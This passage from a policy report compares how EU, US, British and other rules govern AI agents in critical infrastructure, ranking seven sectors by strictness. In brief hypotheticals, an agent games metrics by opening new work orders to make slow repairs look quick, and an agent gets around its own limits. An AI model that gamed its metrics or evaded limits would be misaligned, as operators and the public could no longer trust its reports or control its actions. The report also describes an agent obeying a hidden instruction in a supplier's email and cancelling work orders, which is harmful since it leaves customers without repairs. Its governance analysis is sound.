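Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A distributor could comply and still know little about its agent. Six months of logs would cover only about 100 outages at the distributor's usual rate, too few to reveal a rare mistake. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. For critical infrastructure, it normally lets the vendor assess its own product, so high-risk status does not guarantee that an independent inspector has examined the agent.

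Agents hardly appear in the Act's text. The Digital Omnibus added "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes that inspection bodies use when they apply for approval, but no duties depend on the code.

### NIS2's deadlines and the board's liability

NIS2 already applies, and it covers more of what the distributor's agent does than the AI Act does. It applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and banking. These organisations must manage the risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. An agent with access to work orders and purchasing is part of those systems, whether or not the AI Act classifies it as high-risk.

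An operator must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to its services or considerable damage to others. This could include an AI agent cancelling every open work order during a storm because of a hidden instruction in a supplier's email.

| Report | Deadline | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 3 a.m. on Wednesday (24 hours) | Whether the distributor suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected |
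| Incident notification | 3 a.m. on Friday (72 hours) | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely cause and the remedies |

An incident does not have to involve an attacker, so the distributor might also have to report it if a faulty update had made the agent cancel the orders. The 72-hour deadline is hard to meet when an agent is involved, because somebody has to reconstruct what the agent read and did before crews have finished repairing the damage.

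The directive also requires board members to approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training, and they can be held liable if the organisation breaks these duties. For the most important operators, which NIS2 calls essential entities, national laws must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For other covered organisations, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. A board that approved broad access for an agent without asking how anyone would withdraw it would struggle to defend that decision after such an incident.

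### The US reporting rule and executive order

CIRCIA would create a similar duty in the United States. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that operators would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress passed the law in 2022, but CISA missed the legal deadline for the detailed rule, and a government shutdown delayed the rule further.

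CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November. The deadlines are settled, but the exact scope is not. Many operators already report incidents to other regulators, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to those regulators' requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

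CIRCIA may cover fewer agent failures than NIS2 because it concerns events that endanger systems or data without lawful authority. An attacker who takes over the agent clearly lacks that authority, but an agent that cancels work orders by mistake is using permissions the distributor gave it. An agent that gets around its own limits is harder to classify, and CIRCIA's final rule may not settle whether it has lawful authority.

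The White House also issued an executive order on AI in August 2026. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) considers how the order could change cybersecurity, funding and security standards for essential services. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, so this one would bind a private distributor only through the rules, grants or contracts that follow.

### NIST's frameworks and the "super intelligence" label

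NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to every kind of organisation. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is too general for a distributor to use in deciding whether its agent may send out crews, so NIST writes profiles that adapt it to particular uses.

Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced work on a profile for critical infrastructure in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on 7 April 2026. The concept note explicitly mentions AI agents, and its first example is an agent that responds to cyber incidents by itself within tested and verified guardrails. The profile is also meant to help operators state their requirements in a form vendors can act on, which would be useful to a distributor negotiating over model versions and logs.

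NIST's concept note lists deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. An agent built on a language model cannot easily provide the first two. NIST could ask for them only in the software around the model, or accept test results instead. NIST does not choose between these options in the note, though the choice may affect operators more than anything else in the profile.

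NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, covers AI agents in general. It supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's posts on agent identity are part of the initiative. None of this binds an operator unless a regulator or contract requires it.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's newer label for AI, though researchers normally use the term for a system far more capable than any human. NIST describes the draft as the successor to the AI framework, and it keeps the same four functions.

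The change can still cause confusion. An operator looking for federal advice on agents now has to search under both names, because the April concept note uses "AI" and the October incident practices use "SI". A vendor could also quote the new label as if it were praise. A distributor's contract should therefore define the software it covers by what the software does.

### The May 2026 six-agency guidance

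*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the most detailed government advice on securing agents. Its authors are ASD's ACSC, CISA, the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | Example at the distributor |
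|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone misuses what it has | An attacker gets the agent to order parts repeatedly |
| Design and configuration | An insecure set-up leaves gaps | The purchasing system relies on permissions it loaded hours ago |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | The agent opens new work orders to make slow repairs look quick |
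| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | The agent accepts a false stock count from its helper |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | The logs record a payment but not the reason for it |

The categories overlap, and one incident can involve several of them. They are most useful for checking a risk assessment for gaps. If the distributor had listed 30 risks and all of them concerned privileges, it would know to look for risks in the other categories.

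The advice covers an agent's design, development, deployment and operation in turn, and states which readers each part is for. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes rather than as a separate discipline. They wrote mainly about agents in office IT and refer readers to the December 2025 principles for operational technology.

The document has no legal force, and its disclaimer states that the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice. A regulator or court could still use it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done, so a distributor that departs from it should write down why.

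### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many organisations in the Netwrix survey already use it for higher-risk or sensitive tasks. The agencies open their guidance by observing that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence.

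Parts of the guidance are also written for agents that do more than low-risk work. An organisation that strictly followed the restriction to low-risk work would have little need for the guidance's controls on high-impact actions, such as temporary credentials and extra approvals. CISA's announcement summarises the main recommendations and includes the warning against broad access, but omits this restriction.

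Other parts of government are encouraging adoption. Sheh and Stanley want the NIST profile to give every infrastructure sector "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". The two positions are compatible, since the agencies are cautious because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. Operators could start with low-risk tasks and expand as better standards appear. However, operators are buying agents now, and the profile that might justify wider use began as a concept note only in April.

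The restriction is a sensible default for an operator that has not yet gathered evidence about its agent. It is too blunt as a general rule, because the agencies do not define "low-risk" and the rule ignores the risk of the alternative, which at the distributor might be one tired dispatcher handling seven faults at 3 a.m. If the distributor followed the rule literally, the agent could reserve parts and update work orders, but a person would have to confirm every crew assignment. That would be a good arrangement for the first storm season. Afterwards, the distributor could use the results from shadow mode and the dispatchers' corrections to decide whether to let the agent send crews alone.

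### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a different approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers agents specifically, but it does not confine them to low-risk tasks. It asks organisations to do four things:

1. Assess the risks beforehand, and limit them by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
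2. Make people meaningfully accountable, with approval required at significant points such as irreversible actions, and with precautions against automation bias.
3. Apply technical controls, including tests before launch, a gradual roll-out and monitoring afterwards.
4. Help the people who use the agent to act responsibly, by telling them what it can do and training them.

For the distributor, the first step would separate tasks that the six agencies' restriction treats alike. Reserving stock is easy to reverse and involves little sensitive data, so the agent could do it alone. Sending a crew to a damaged line is harder to reverse and could hurt someone, so it would need tighter limits or a person's approval. This approach is more practical than a ban on everything above low risk, but it relies on the operator to judge the risk, and the operator may be under pressure to find its own agent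 safe enough.

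## Which sectors face the strictest requirements

Under Singapore's framework, operators judge for themselves how risky their agents are. Nuclear plants, airlines and makers of medical devices have less freedom, because a regulator must approve some of their systems and staff in advance. Of the seven sectors compared here, aviation and nuclear power have the strictest rules overall and water has the weakest. The other four are harder to rank because each is strict in some respects and lenient in others.

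### Five tests of strictness

Rules can be strict in five ways that affect an agent:

- **Approval before use:** whether a regulator has to agree before the system starts work.
- **Named responsible persons:** whether the law requires particular people, licensed or approved for the job, to answer for the work.
- **Evidence standard:** how much the company has to prove about the system, and to whom.
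- **Reporting deadline:** how soon the company must tell a regulator that something has gone wrong.
- **Penalty:** what the company or its managers stand to lose.

How strict a sector's requirements are is separate from how much harm a failure could cause. A bank that reports a computer failure a day late has broken a strict rule, even if it hurt nobody. A wrong chemical dose at a small water works could poison a town, yet regulators may never have examined the software that set it.

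Most of the rules below are American, with European and British ones for finance and telecommunications. A sector with lenient rules in one country may face stricter ones in another. The AI Act and NIS2 add general duties in the EU.

### Nuclear power

Part 53, a new set of US rules for commercial reactors, bars plants from letting anyone but a licensed operator manipulate the controls, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Existing plants have long had a similar rule. The eCFR defines controls as mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's reactivity or power level, such as the drive that moves the control rods. Part 53 lets staff use equipment that affects the power level less directly, but only while an operator monitors the condition of the plant.

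These rules effectively block an agent from moving control rods today, though how they would apply is less obvious. If the agent counts as "anyone", the rule forbids this use, since only a person can hold a licence. The owner could argue instead that the agent is part of the plant, like the automatic systems that already adjust or shut down reactors. But the owner would then have to show that the agent meets the standards for such equipment, and a language model could not meet several of them.

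The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not think it needs a new set of rules for AI. In October 2024 it published a review of its regulations and of more than 500 regulatory guides, which explain how a plant can comply. The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clearer guidance. The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, found potential gaps in 71 of the guides, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

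Many of the gaps arise because the guides are written as if a person does the work. The largest group concerns periodic testing and monitoring. Others concern radiation protection, which the guides reserve for certified professionals, and operator training, which might have to change if AI took over some of the controls. Some guides explain how to keep the air in the control room breathable, which would matter less in a plant that ran without staff. Most of the binding regulations are more flexible because they require an action to be completed without specifying who must do it.

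In a few places the regulations specify the method. Models of a reactor's emergency cooling must be based on physics, so a plant could not replace them with a machine-learning model that had only learned to predict the same results.

Proving that an AI system is reliable enough is a bigger obstacle than the wording of the guides. In a 2024 joint paper on AI, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", as quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk. Tests can put an upper limit on a failure rate under the conditions they cover, so the warning sounds too strong. But a reactor's safety analysis needs a figure that also covers rare accidents, where test data are scarcest.

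CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that their paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. ONR has since commissioned NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which considers how regulation could safely enable AI in nuclear operations and proposes a way to adopt it in the near future.

Part 53 relaxes the rules for one type of reactor. The law firm Perkins Coie says some new designs can meet the safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an accident. At these plants, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to any individual whose job may involve the controls, provided they follow the plant's procedures, so staff do not each need an individual licence. The general licence still goes to people, so it would not cover an agent. But the principle could eventually help agents, because the regulator asks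 less of whoever runs a plant if the plant stays safe when they make mistakes.

An agent that plans maintenance or sorts event reports faces far fewer obstacles, as long as it does not interact with the controls or safety systems. The partnership automating reactor control at US national laboratories is a weak precedent for commercial plants, because the Department of Energy generally oversees its own reactors without an NRC licence.

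The NRC requires nuclear plants to report a declared emergency within one hour. It can fine them hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation per day and order them to shut down.

### Aviation

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new design, and the approval covers the software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard, makers must trace each requirement to code, which they cannot do for a language model.

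The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Fixed systems are much easier to fit into the existing process because engineers can test the version that will fly. The roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building experience. It also warns against treating AI like a person, since responsibility must stay with the people who design and operate it.

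The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels: assistance to people, teamwork between people and AI, and advanced automation. Its first detailed proposals, published in late 2025, focus on the first two.

Aviation also depends heavily on named individuals. Under US rules, the pilot in command has final authority over a flight and is directly responsible for it. After maintenance, an authorised person must approve the aircraft for return to service.

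Suppose an airline had a maintenance agent much like the distributor's outage-response agent. It could read an engine's sensor data, find a worn pump, order a new one, book a mechanic and draft the maintenance record. But the rule would not allow it to sign the aircraft back into service, even if it judged pumps better than the mechanic did. The agent could therefore do most of the work, but a human would have to check it just before the step that exposes passengers to a mistake.

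Airlines must notify US accident investigators immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The FAA can ground aircraft and withdraw an airline's certificate.

### Electricity

In the United States, the rules for the high-voltage grid are quite strict, but the rules for local networks vary by state. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. The maximum fine in eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* is $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $47.5 million. Actual fines are usually much smaller.

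#### Certified operators

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires certified operators in the control-room positions that run the high-voltage grid in real time. Uncertified staff may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it.

A transmission company could not leave an agent to run its control room alone at night, because failing to staff a position with a certified operator is always a violation of the highest severity, however well the agent performs. The company must also keep evidence of who was on duty, including work schedules and certificate numbers, for three years or the time since its last audit, whichever is longer.

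The standard does not limit how much the agent may do while the operator is there. An operator who approved 6,000 actions in one shift, at about 7 seconds each, would satisfy the staffing rule even if they caught none of the errors.

#### Security standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the grid's computers. A blog post on Energy Central points out that almost all of them predate the rise of generative AI, so they neither permit nor prohibit it. They still affect what a company can do with an agent. For example, one standard requires background checks and training for people with access to important systems. A company cannot run a background check on an agent, so it would have to check the people who can change or instruct it.

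Another standard, CIP-010, requires companies to record the configuration of these systems, including software versions and security patches, and to authorise changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without altering the recorded configuration. A company using the tool could then pass its audit without having tested the new model.

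Cloud services cause a similar difficulty because the standards developed around equipment on a company's own premises. NERC (2026) recommends raising the priority of its project on third-party cloud services from medium to high. In the meantime, FERC has approved updated standards, effective in May 2026, that let companies use virtual machines and other newer technology securely. FERC was concerned about an exception for equipment that cannot meet a requirement, and told NERC to set clear criteria for using the exception.

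NERC's standards apply most strictly to systems that it classes as having a medium or high impact on the grid. NERC found that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside those classes. It warned that attackers could combine many small intrusions into a large one.

Agents could create the same problem without an attacker. If 40 solar farms of 50 megawatts each used the same vendor's agent, one faulty update could affect 2,000 megawatts, about as much as two large reactors produce. Each farm might still count as low-impact unless the regulator treated the vendor's system as a control centre. According to Lee, operators have made some of the earliest attempts to put agents in the control loop at solar, wind and battery farms. Agents may therefore be starting out where the grid's rules are relatively light.

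Companies must report a cyber incident within an hour of determining that it qualifies under the standards. A mistake by the agent would usually not qualify if no attacker was involved.

#### New York's audit

The outage-response agent mostly falls outside these federal standards because the distributor runs local lines. In the United States, a state commission would be its main regulator.

New York's commission has gone further than most. On 17 September 2026 it gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. The commission will compare those policies with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission was worried about hallucinations, cyberattacks, configuration errors and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Utilities will have to file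 updates twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

The commission defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This covers both the outage-response agent and a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand. An inventory with one line for each would not show that only the agent can send out crews. The commission would learn more if it also asked what each system can do without human approval.

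The order mainly affects how utilities prepare. If the distributor were in New York, it would have to explain its controls to the regulator during normal operation rather than after an accident. The order does not require approval before use or block any particular agent. Walton describes the proceeding as an audit, but the commission has not yet decided what a utility must do if its controls fall short.

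### Water

Failures in water treatment can kill people. In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the water supply of Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000 people. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. Heavy rain had washed manure into a well, and the operators had not chlorinated the water properly and had falsified their records.

US rules cover water quality in much more detail than the computers that control treatment. A 2018 federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to electronic and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both, but they don't have to meet a detailed security standard like NERC's.

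The EPA tried to go further in 2023 by having states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry groups challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. The following year it reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

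The strongest rule for agents restricts who may make decisions at water systems. To receive full federal funding, states must run certification schemes for water operators. Under the EPA's guidelines, only certified staff may make treatment decisions that affect public health. An agent could therefore recommend a higher dose of chlorine, but a certified operator should make the decision. A small plant may have only one certified operator, who also repairs the pumps and answers the phone. If the agent suggests a new dose every 15 minutes, that person is unlikely to check each suggestion properly.

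Voluntary advice is easier to find. In May 2026, *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Snow, 2026) summarised the main advice from the six-agency guidance for members of WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing threat information. However, a waterworks with no security staff may have nobody to put that advice into practice.

New York's audit is an exception because it requires water companies to account for their AI. But the commission regulates private companies, and most Americans get their water from public systems.

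A water system must warn the public within 24 hours if dangerous bacteria reach the supply. Fines under federal drinking water law can reach tens of thousands of dollars a day, but a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply.

### Finance

Banks have strict duties to manage technology and outside suppliers, and in Britain a regulator can punish individual managers. US guidance on models leaves a gap because it excludes agents.

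#### US model-risk guidance

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on how to test, document and monitor the models they used for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan. Bank regulators replaced it in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

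The guidance recommends that a large bank validate any statistical formula it uses to estimate whether customers will repay their loans, and monitor the results. Because of the exclusion, the guidance does not apply to an agent that reads the same customers' files and moves money between their accounts. Whatever software it uses, a bank must still operate safely, prevent money laundering, supervise its suppliers, and tell its regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

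American Banker argues that the new guidance leaves banks to work out for themselves how to govern agents. The regulators plan to ask the public how banks use AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. Any new guidance would normally come well after the public responds, so banks may have to wait some time for it.

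#### The EU's DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, and it applies to agents because they are part of a firm's information technology. The board has ultimate responsibility for managing the risk.

DORA's rules on suppliers would affect agents most. A firm must have the right to inspect and audit any supplier whose service supports an important function, and a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its own customers. The firm must also test the systems behind important functions at least once a year.

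Under DORA, a bank could not properly sign a contract for an agent that releases payments if the vendor refused audits or could not explain what would happen if the developer withdrew the model. DORA would not stop the bank from using a different agent for the same work, and it does not limit how often that agent may make mistakes.

A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report is due within another 72 hours. The four-hour limit is shorter than NIS2's 24-hour limit for an early warning, though the two periods start at different points. If an agent paid the wrong suppliers, staff might not notice for a week, but they would then have very little time to reconstruct what it had done.

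#### Senior managers in Britain

In Britain, a bank needs regulators' approval for the people who fill its most senior posts. Each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. There is no fixed limit on the fine.

A case that predates AI agents shows how this might work. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a sister company, and the move left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had accepted the supplier's assurances too easily and had not made sure that it was ready.

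A manager who approved a payments agent because the vendor called it "fully tested" would be in a similar position. This gives one person a strong reason to ask which version the vendor tested, on what kind of payments, and how often it failed, without blocking the agent. It may also make managers too cautious, since a failure could end their careers but a modest improvement would earn them little credit.

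### Health care

Software counts as a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most devices of moderate or high risk before anyone can sell them. Software for administrative work, such as booking appointments or allocating beds, is usually exempt.

Some software that advises doctors is exempt too. To qualify, it must give recommendations to a professional who can review the reasons independently and need not rely mainly on the software. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.

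This exemption separates assistants from agents more clearly than almost any other rule. A program that reads a patient's records and recommends an antibiotic may need no authorisation if it shows its reasons and a doctor decides. If the same program orders the drug itself, it no longer fits the exemption, because no professional reviews the recommendation. The maker would then probably need the FDA's authorisation to sell it, even though the hospital may regard the change as minor.

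Updates are a problem for AI devices because a significant change normally needs a new authorisation. Since 2022, US law has let makers agree future changes in advance. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining the software on data from more hospitals.
2. The method for making and testing the change, including the results it must achieve.
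3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes affect one another.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without asking the FDA again. For example, a plan for software that recommends insulin doses might allow a retrained version to be released only if it makes no more dosing errors than the old one on 5,000 recorded cases. Using the software to treat a different disease would need a new authorisation.

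These plans suit changes that the maker can describe and test beforehand. They are a poor fit for an agent built on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may replace the model in six months with one that differs in ways nobody could have described in the plan. The maker could then keep the old model for as long as the company offers it, or apply again.

Reporting deadlines for medical devices are comparatively long. A manufacturer usually has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or five working days if it must act urgently to prevent more harm. Hospitals have ten working days. The FDA can have a dangerous product withdrawn, but its fines for device violations are much smaller than those in banking.

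### Telecommunications

Telephone companies have automated their networks for longer than most infrastructure operators have. The industry association TM Forum grades this automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all conditions. At level 3, the network can adjust itself in some areas under conditions that people have set. At level 4, it predicts problems and deals with them across several areas.

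A high level is a description, often based on the company's own assessment, and does not show that a regulator has approved anything or that the automation is reliable. The numbers also don't match those of other schemes. In Tuan and Sanyal's operating envelope, L3 is the highest level and means that the agent acts alone, so a vendor that advertises a "level 3 agent" should say which scale it uses.

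The binding rules mostly concern security. Under Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing failure. Regulations under the Act require companies to make a board-level person or committee responsible for security. They also require each user or system with access to the network's functions to have a credential that identifies it individually. An agent that repairs faults would therefore need its own credential and could not use an engineer's login.

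The credential rule does not prevent an agent with the right credential from making a bad change. In September 2025, a routine firewall upgrade at the Australian company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls for about 13 hours, and the authorities linked the failure to several deaths. Nobody had broken into the network, and an agent that made the same change under its own name would have satisfied the rule.

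Fast reporting is common in telecommunications. In the United States, telephone companies have had two hours to notify the regulator after discovering a large outage.

### Where strict rules and severe harm don't match

Water has the clearest mismatch between risk and regulation. A treatment error can kill people within days, but a treatment plant can start using new control software without any regulator's approval. This is partly because small towns' water utilities, unlike the owners of reactors and airliners, cannot afford a team to deal with regulators. Applying nuclear or aviation rules to them might add paperwork without making them safer. Shared help, such as a state engineer who tests agents for many small utilities, would probably do more good than a copy of NERC's standards.

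Requirements in aviation and nuclear power became strict partly because past accidents attracted worldwide attention. Contaminated water attracts less attention because it tends to harm one town at a time.

Finance has the opposite mismatch. A mistaken payment can often be reversed, yet a British manager can be personally fined for poorly supervising the system that made it. Some of this strictness is justified because a failure at one large bank can spread to others, but the strict rules also cover many systems that could never cause a crisis.

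Mismatches also arise within sectors, because rules usually apply to a particular machine or job, such as a reactor's controls or a transmission operator's work, and an agent can do harm without being involved in either. The distributor's agent needs no approval to send repair crews, yet it could leave a hospital without one for hours. A company that wanted to sell a device for the same hospital's patients might wait months for permission.

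The absence of a strict rule therefore gives infrastructure operators only weak evidence that a use is safe. Rule-makers may have been thinking only about people and fixed equipment.

### Do strict rules delay useful agents?

They must delay some. It is hard to measure how many, because companies seldom announce the agents they decided not to build.

Delaying an agent's approval can harm customers. If the outage-response agent restored power half an hour sooner in each of the distributor's 200 outages a year, and the average outage affected 300 homes, customers would gain 200 × 300 × 0.5 = 30,000 home-hours of electricity a year. If a regulator took two years to approve the agent, they would miss out on 60,000 home-hours. The dispatch to the wrong side of the river deprived 40 homes of electricity for five hours each, or 200 home-hours, so on this measure the delay would be as bad as 300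 such mistakes.

The calculation leaves out the customer who went to hospital, and it would leave out a worker killed on a live line. It also assumes that the agent works as well as the vendor promised, which is what the approval is supposed to establish. If the agent saved no time, the delay would not have harmed customers.

The Trump administration makes a similar argument about nuclear power, calling the NRC's approach "outdated and overly risk-averse" and saying it holds back the reactors that energy-intensive industries need. In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders objects to the administration's proposal to cut the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminate nearly 200 jobs. Saunders thinks the regulator has only recently begun to take the special problems of AI seriously, and that the cuts would weaken its ability to refuse unsafe systems.

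The administration's complaint is mainly about reactor licensing, so it has little bearing on agents. Even if the NRC is too cautious, cutting its staff could slow approvals, because someone has to work out how to evaluate AI. The gap analysis suggests that the lack of an evaluation method is a bigger obstacle than outright bans, since most of the regulations do not require a human.

Missing rules can also cause delay. A cautious US bank might postpone a useful agent because it does not know what its examiners will later expect, while a bolder bank goes ahead with weak controls. A clear standard would help the cautious bank and restrain the bolder one. Regulators left agents out of SR 26-2 because the technology is changing quickly. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but regulators could still have asked banks to limit an agent's permissions and record its actions.

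Two of the strict regimes reduce the delay without lowering the standard much. The maker of a medical device can update it quickly under a change plan once the FDA has approved the plan's tests. Part 53 eases the rules for reactor operators if the reactor stays safe without their help. A regulator of electricity distributors could combine these ideas. It might let a distributor update its agent freely if the new model passes agreed storm simulations, and ask for less evidence about the model where relays, interlocks and fixed limits would contain its mistakes.

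Such a scheme would not suit every use. The distributor would still need strong evidence about decisions that fixed limits cannot make safe, such as which of six faults the next crew should repair.

### The ranking

In the table, 1 is the strictest, and an equals sign marks a tie. The ranks are judgements about the rules described above, so another country's laws could change the order. The health care row mainly covers medical devices, and the electricity row covers the high-voltage grid. A local electricity distributor would rank lower on most tests.

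Sectors rank highest for named persons if a regulator approves someone for a particular post or type of equipment, which is stricter than a general certificate. They rank highest for penalties if a regulator can realistically stop the company from operating. Severity of harm does not affect the ranks.

| Sector | Approval before use | Named persons | Evidence standard | Reporting deadline | Penalty |
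|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1= (aircraft and their software) | 1= (pilots, mechanics) | 1= (requirements traced to code) | 1 (immediately) | 1= (grounding, loss of certificate) |
| Nuclear power | 1= (plants and their safety systems) | 1= (licensed reactor operators) | 1= (safety analysis, including rare accidents) | 2= (1 hour) | 1= (shutdown, fines) |
| Finance | 4= (none for software) | 1= (approved senior managers in Britain) | 4= (yearly tests under DORA) | 5 (4 to 24 hours in the EU) | 1= (loss of licence, unlimited fines in Britain) |
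| Health care | 3 (most devices of moderate or high risk) | 4= (licensed clinicians) | 3 (depends on the device's risk) | 7 (5 working days to 30 days) | 6 (withdrawal of the product, smaller fines) |
| Electricity | 4= (none for software) | 4= (certified operators) | 4= (audited security records) | 2= (1 hour for cyber incidents) | 5 (up to $1.58 million per violation per day) |
| Telecommunications | 4= (none for software) | 7 (a board member or committee in Britain) | 6 (security tests at suitable intervals) | 4 (2 hours for large US outages) | 4 (up to 10% of turnover in Britain) |
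| Water | 4= (none for software) | 4= (certified operators) | 7 (a risk assessment every five years) | 6 (24 hours for dangerous contamination) | 7 (tens of thousands of dollars a day) |
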